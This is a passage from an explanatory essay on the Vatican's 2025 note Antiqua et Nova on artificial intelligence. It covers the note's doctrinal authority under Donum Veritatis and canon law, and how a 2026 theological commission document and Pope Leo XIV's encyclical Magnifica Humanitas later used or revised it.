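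*Antiqua et Nova* discusses existential risk separately, under warfare. In paragraph 101, the note describes the move from machines that kill precisely on their own to machines capable of large-scale destruction as "a small step". It reports the concern of some AI researchers that such technology could threaten the survival of whole regions or even of humanity, and says the danger "demands serious attention". It connects this danger with the Second Vatican Council's call, made in the nuclear age, for people to think about war in an entirely new way.

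Antiqua et Nova says in paragraph 102 that the theoretical risks of AI deserve attention, but that "the more immediate and pressing concern" is misuse by malicious people. Its reason is that nobody can predict what AI will be able to do, whereas past atrocities show what people do with power. This is a good reason to take misuse seriously, but a weaker one for putting loss of control second, because history can contain no record of a technology that did not yet exist. The dicasteries' view of AI as a tool doesn't reduce the danger of losing control either, since a system without freedom or conscience could still do great harm if its operators were unable to stop it.

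## The Note's authority and its use since 2025

*Antiqua et Nova* contains both old Catholic doctrine about the human person and descriptions of how software worked in early 2025. The Church does not ask Catholics to treat the two alike. The Church's rules for distinguishing them are decades older than the Note and start with the type of document.

### The label "Note"

The dicasteries call their text a "Note" in the title and in paragraphs 3 and 5, and the Vatican's daily bulletin used the same word. Many accounts, including Filipović's, call it a "doctrinal note". The doctrine dicastery uses that longer title for some texts, including the 2007 one on evangelization and both of its notes of November 2025. It may have left "doctrinal" off the AI text because its partner, the culture dicastery, is not responsible for doctrine, but this is a guess. The adjective probably makes little difference,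 since a text's weight depends much more on how the pope approved it and on what it teaches.

*AI and the Vatican*, an article on the website of an encyclopedia of religion and science, gives a stronger reason to see the Note as unusual. The article notes that in recent decades the doctrine dicastery has often used notes to correct doctrinal errors, review practices contrary to the faith or reaffirm truths that the surrounding culture doubts. This Note was mainly meant to help believers and non-believers understand what AI is and how to use it well. The article also finds the Note's ethical principles strikingly close to UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, and traces the main lines of such international texts back to the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, a short list from a conference of AI researchers in California. Many of the Note's rules therefore have support independent of the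 Vatican.

The contrast with earlier notes is only partial, because the dicasteries were also correcting errors. They reject the assumption that "intelligence" means the same thing in people and machines, and they warn against idolatry of AI.

### Common and specific approval

The main rule on papal approval is in *Donum Veritatis*, which the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith (now the doctrine dicastery) issued in 1990 as an instruction on the work of theologians. According to paragraph 18, the office's documents "participate in the ordinary magisterium of the successor of Peter" if the pope expressly approves them. The magisterium is the Church's teaching authority, and "ordinary" covers a pope's regular teaching, as opposed to rare solemn definitions.

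A pope can approve a department's text in two ways. In common form, he allows the department to issue it, and it remains the department's act. In specific form (*in forma specifica*), he adopts the text as his own act, and the document has to say so. John Paul II approved *Ecclesiae de Mysterio*, an instruction on how far lay people may share in the work of priests, this way in 1997. A department needs the pope's specific approval to depart from general church law, and church judges need his permission to review an act he has approved in this form.

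The closing formula records that Francis approved the Note and ordered its publication, but does not mention specific form. He therefore approved it in common form, which makes it a text of the two dicasteries rather than his own. He still approved it expressly, which is all paragraph 18 requires, so the Note shares in his ordinary teaching authority.

Paragraph 18 covers only documents of the doctrine dicastery, which issued the Note jointly with the culture dicastery. The doctrine dicastery's part in issuing it is very likely enough for the paragraph to apply. The paragraph would not have applied if the culture dicastery had published the same text alone, even with the pope's approval.

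### What Catholics owe to such a text

In paragraph 23, *Donum Veritatis* sets out three responses to Church teaching. When the Church infallibly declares that God has revealed something, Catholics must respond with faith. When it definitively teaches a truth closely connected with revelation, they must firmly accept and hold that truth. When it teaches without intending to settle a matter definitively, they owe "religious submission of will and intellect".

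The dicasteries never claim to be teaching definitively, so anything new in the Note calls for religious submission at most. They also repeat much older doctrine, such as the teaching that God created human beings in his image. Catholics already owed that teaching a stronger response, and repeating it in a note does not weaken the obligation.

The idea of religious submission comes from section 25 of *Lumen Gentium*, the Second Vatican Council's 1964 constitution on the Church, and canon 752 of the 1983 Code of Canon Law makes it a legal requirement. The canon distinguishes it from the assent of faith, limits it to doctrine on faith or morals, and requires Catholics to avoid whatever disagrees with such doctrine. Translators have disagreed about how strongly to render the Latin word *obsequium*, with some choosing "submission" and others "respect". The Congregation for the Doctrine of the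 Faith took the stronger view, insisting that the response "cannot be simply exterior or disciplinary", so a Catholic who privately dismisses a teaching and keeps quiet has not given religious submission.

The instruction allows that a theologian may honestly have difficulty with a teaching. He may not reject it just because it is not evidently true or because the opposite seems more probable. He should study it, and if the problem remains, he should take it to the Church authorities and not to the mass media. If he still cannot agree, he has a duty to stay open to further examination, which, according to the instruction, may be a hard trial for "a loyal spirit".

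Paragraph 34 adds that official teaching "has a validity beyond its argumentation". This matters for *Antiqua et Nova*, which relies heavily on argument. A gap in its reasoning, such as the inference that AI is never responsible for anything because people made it, does not by itself free Catholics to reject the conclusion. Non-Catholic readers, whom the dicasteries also hoped to reach, can judge the conclusion only by the argument for it.

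### Separating doctrine from passing facts

Paragraph 24 of *Donum Veritatis* contains the most useful rule for a document about technology. When the Church speaks on a question still under discussion, its statement may include "contingent and conjectural elements" as well as solid principles, and it can take time to tell them apart. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith conceded that some documents on practical matters might have deficiencies, though it denied that the Church is habitually mistaken in such judgements. It said theologians should judge a statement's authority by the kind of document, how insistently the Church repeats the teaching and how the teaching is expressed.

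These tests give very different results for two sentences of the Note. In paragraph 39 the dicasteries hold that, between a human and a machine, only the human is truly a moral agent. This is a statement about morals, made without hedging. Filipović reads it as a consequence of the Note's whole account of the person, in which human beings grasp reality through their bodies and relationships and are therefore free. The Church has taught for centuries that people are free and answer for what they do, and Vatican diplomats had already denied that autonomous weapons could ever be morally responsible. Only the modest rank of a note weakens the statement's authority.

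Catholics therefore owe religious submission to the teaching in paragraph 39, most clearly to its main practical point, that people may not pass their moral responsibility to a machine. The claim that no machine could ever become a moral agent is less secure because it extends an old doctrine about human beings to things the Church has only recently begun to discuss.

In paragraph 8, the dicasteries describe current AI as "narrow" systems "typically designed to handle specific and limited functions", such as translating languages, classifying images and answering questions. This description was already doubtful in January 2025, when a single commercial chatbot could do all three, and general-purpose systems have taken on many more tasks since. The description is not doctrine on faith or morals, so canon 752 does not cover it. A Catholic can reject it and still accept paragraph 39, which does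 not depend on AI being narrow.

Other passages are harder to classify as doctrine or empirical claims. In paragraph 12 the dicasteries write that AI has sophisticated abilities to perform tasks "but not the ability to think". By thinking they almost certainly mean the grasp of truth that Aquinas called intellect, because they turn next to philosophy and theology. In that sense, the sentence belongs to their doctrine of the soul. If they meant solving unfamiliar problems, researchers could test the claim, and the Church would have no special competence to decide the result.

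*AI and the Vatican* follows them in treating the difference between human and artificial intelligence as one "of substance, not of degree". It compares AI to a high-speed train, which moves much faster than people can walk but still needs someone to decide where it goes. The comparison fits a system that carries out a fixed instruction better than one that chooses its own intermediate aims, as the dicasteries accept some AI can.

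The call to ban autonomous weapons combines a moral principle with a political judgement. A Catholic diplomat could accept that no machine should ever choose to kill a person and still doubt that states would obey a treaty. Under paragraph 24, this doubt concerns a practical judgement, on which the Church claims less certainty.

### "Not the final word"

Tighe's remark to Vatican News that the Note was not the final word on AI is consistent with this account. Because he was one of the four signatories, the remark is good evidence of how they saw their work. But he made it in an interview, about a subject that would go on developing, and he did not say that Catholics could ignore the text in the meantime.

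Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger, then head of the doctrine office and later Pope Benedict XVI, used a similar phrase with a more exact meaning when he presented *Donum Veritatis* to journalists. In *Theology is not private idea of theologian*, Ratzinger (1990) explained that some official decisions are "a sort of provisional disposition", an exercise of pastoral prudence that is not intended as the last word on a matter. Their core remains valid, but details that depended on the circumstances may need correcting.

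Ratzinger's examples were nineteenth-century popes' statements on religious freedom and the Church's early twentieth-century decisions against modernism, especially those of its Biblical Commission. He thought the decisions against modernism had been justified as a warning against hasty adaptation, even though later developments superseded their details. The example of religious freedom shows how hard it can be to know in advance which parts of a text will last. Several of those popes condemned a general right to religious freedom, and many Catholics in the 1860s would have counted that condemnation as part of the core, but the Second Vatican Council affirmed such a right in 1965. The same could happen with the Note. Paragraph 8 is plainly a detail, but the dicasteries' claims about what machines can never do are harder to classify.

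Some readers give the Note less weight than its formal standing would suggest. Although Filipović uses the label "doctrinal note", he treats the text as a contribution to a continuing debate and calls it "primarily a socio-ethical paper". He objects that people can never approach the truth without tools, so human understanding already involves technology. He also finds the Note's political analysis weak, because the dicasteries worry about a few powerful companies controlling AI but do not explain what anyone should do about it. Even a strict reading of *Donum Veritatis* permits these criticisms, since they concern what the Note leaves out and how well it argues. Scandroglio thought much more highly of the Note, but he too was judging its thoroughness rather than how far it binds Catholics.

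### The theologians' document of March 2026

Francis died on 21 April 2025, less than three months after the Note came out. The Note kept its standing, because a department's document does not lapse when the pope who approved it dies. Francis's successor, Leo XIV, took up the subject of AI immediately. He said he had chosen his name partly because the Church faced "another industrial revolution" and developments in AI, as it had faced the first industrial revolution under Leo XIII.

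In a message to a UN-backed AI summit that July, Leo said that so much innovation was making many people ask what it means to be human and what humanity's place in the world is. The sentence closely follows the end of paragraph 3 of the Note, so someone in the Vatican was evidently using the Note as a source for the new pope's statements.

The International Theological Commission's *Quo vadis, humanitas?* ("Where are you going, humanity?"), published on 4 March 2026, quotes the Note among many other texts. The commission advises the doctrine dicastery, as Zeale's *Vatican releases document on Christian anthropology and the future of humanity* explains. The document mainly criticises transhumanism, which seeks to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death, and posthumanism, which questions whether human beings have anything distinctive to preserve. A subcommittee had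 been working on the text since 2022, well before the Note was published in 2025.

The words *in forma specifica* in the document's preliminary note could be mistaken for papal approval, but they describe the commission members' unanimous vote on the text in 2025. Cardinal Fernández, the commission's president, authorised publication on 9 February 2026 after obtaining Pope Leo's approval. Leo's approval does not give the document the Note's authority, because paragraph 18 of *Donum Veritatis* covers documents issued by the doctrine office itself, and the commission is an advisory body.

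The commission used the Note mostly as a reference work, to avoid explaining AI at length. It cites the Note in at least seven footnotes, which point to its paragraphs on the definition of AI, technological progress, education, misinformation and people's relationship with God. One footnote cites nearly all of the Note's practical part. Another recommends *Encountering Artificial Intelligence*, the book by the culture dicastery's research group.

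The International Theological Commission cites paragraphs 7 to 12 of the Note for the distinction between narrow AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI). These paragraphs include some of the Note's least authoritative and most quickly dated material. The Commission also changed the definition of AGI. The Note defines it as one system able to perform "any task within the scope of human intelligence". The Commission describes it as a future technology that could replace the "computational and operational aspects" of human intelligence, at speeds that quantum processors would make possible. Limiting the definition to those aspects protects the Catholic claim that human intelligence is more than computation. The reference to quantum processors is a weak technical forecast, because AI companies are pursuing general systems on conventional chips.

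Mares (2026), in *Vatican theological commission warns of replacing God*, reported the phrase about replacing aspects of human intelligence as a description of AI in general, but the commission applied it only to AGI. The commission called AGI "still far off" but, a few lines later, left open whether it was a distant dream or an imminent innovation.

The dicasteries and the commission agree that human beings have an irreplaceable moral responsibility. They differ more on control. The dicasteries held that AI systems ultimately pursue goals assigned by humans. The commission writes in paragraph 36 that the system manages its "development objectives" independently, and it warns in paragraph 38 that AGI could have effects that escape human control. The commission does not present this as a correction, and its wording is vague enough to allow a milder reading, but it takes the danger of losing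 control more seriously than the dicasteries did in the Note.

The commission also goes further than the dicasteries, who call generative AI "a tool, not a person" in paragraph 59 of the Note. The commission doubts that sorting good uses from bad ones is enough, because digital technology is "no longer just a tool" and has become an environment in which people live and form their identities. The dicasteries begin to develop this idea in paragraph 41, where they write that technological products reflect the worldview of the people who make, own, use and regulate them.

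### *Magnifica Humanitas*

In 2021 Tighe had made clear that he was not talking about encyclicals, but Leo issued one less than five years later. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), Leo signed the encyclical on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and its subject is "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". The Vatican published it on 25 May. Leo presented it himself, with Fernández among the other speakers. That month he also approved a commission through which seven Vatican bodies, including both departments behind the Note, would share information about their work on AI.

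An encyclical is the pope's own act, so *Magnifica Humanitas* ranks above the Note and does not derive its authority from it. Much of the encyclical's teaching is similar to the Note's. Leo insists that technology is never neutral, defends the dignity of human work, criticises political deepfakes and opposes an arms race in AI.

*Lumen Gentium* names frequent repetition as one sign of how seriously a pope means a teaching to be taken. Catholics therefore have more reason than in January 2025 to give religious submission on the points that the Note and the encyclical share, and they can now find that teaching in a pope's own letter. The Note's description of narrow AI has no more authority than before, and where the encyclical does not address a question, the Note keeps the authority that Francis's approval gave it.

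Leo changed more on war than on any other subject. In paragraph 99 the dicasteries objected that autonomous weapons make war easier to wage and so undermine the principle that it should be a last resort in legitimate self-defence. That principle belongs to just war theory, the traditional Catholic account of when fighting is permissible. Leo shares the worry that weapons under less human control make wars easier to start, but he concludes that the theory, which people had too often used to justify any kind of war, is "outdated". The dicasteries' objection does not depend on the theory, since a pacifist could also make it. But anyone who now cites paragraph 99 as the Church's framework for judging military AI has to read it with the encyclical, which prevails where the two conflict.

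The distinction between principles and passing facts also applies to encyclicals. Leo's warning that some weapons are already beyond human control is a judgement about existing machines, and better evidence could correct it without changing his moral teaching.
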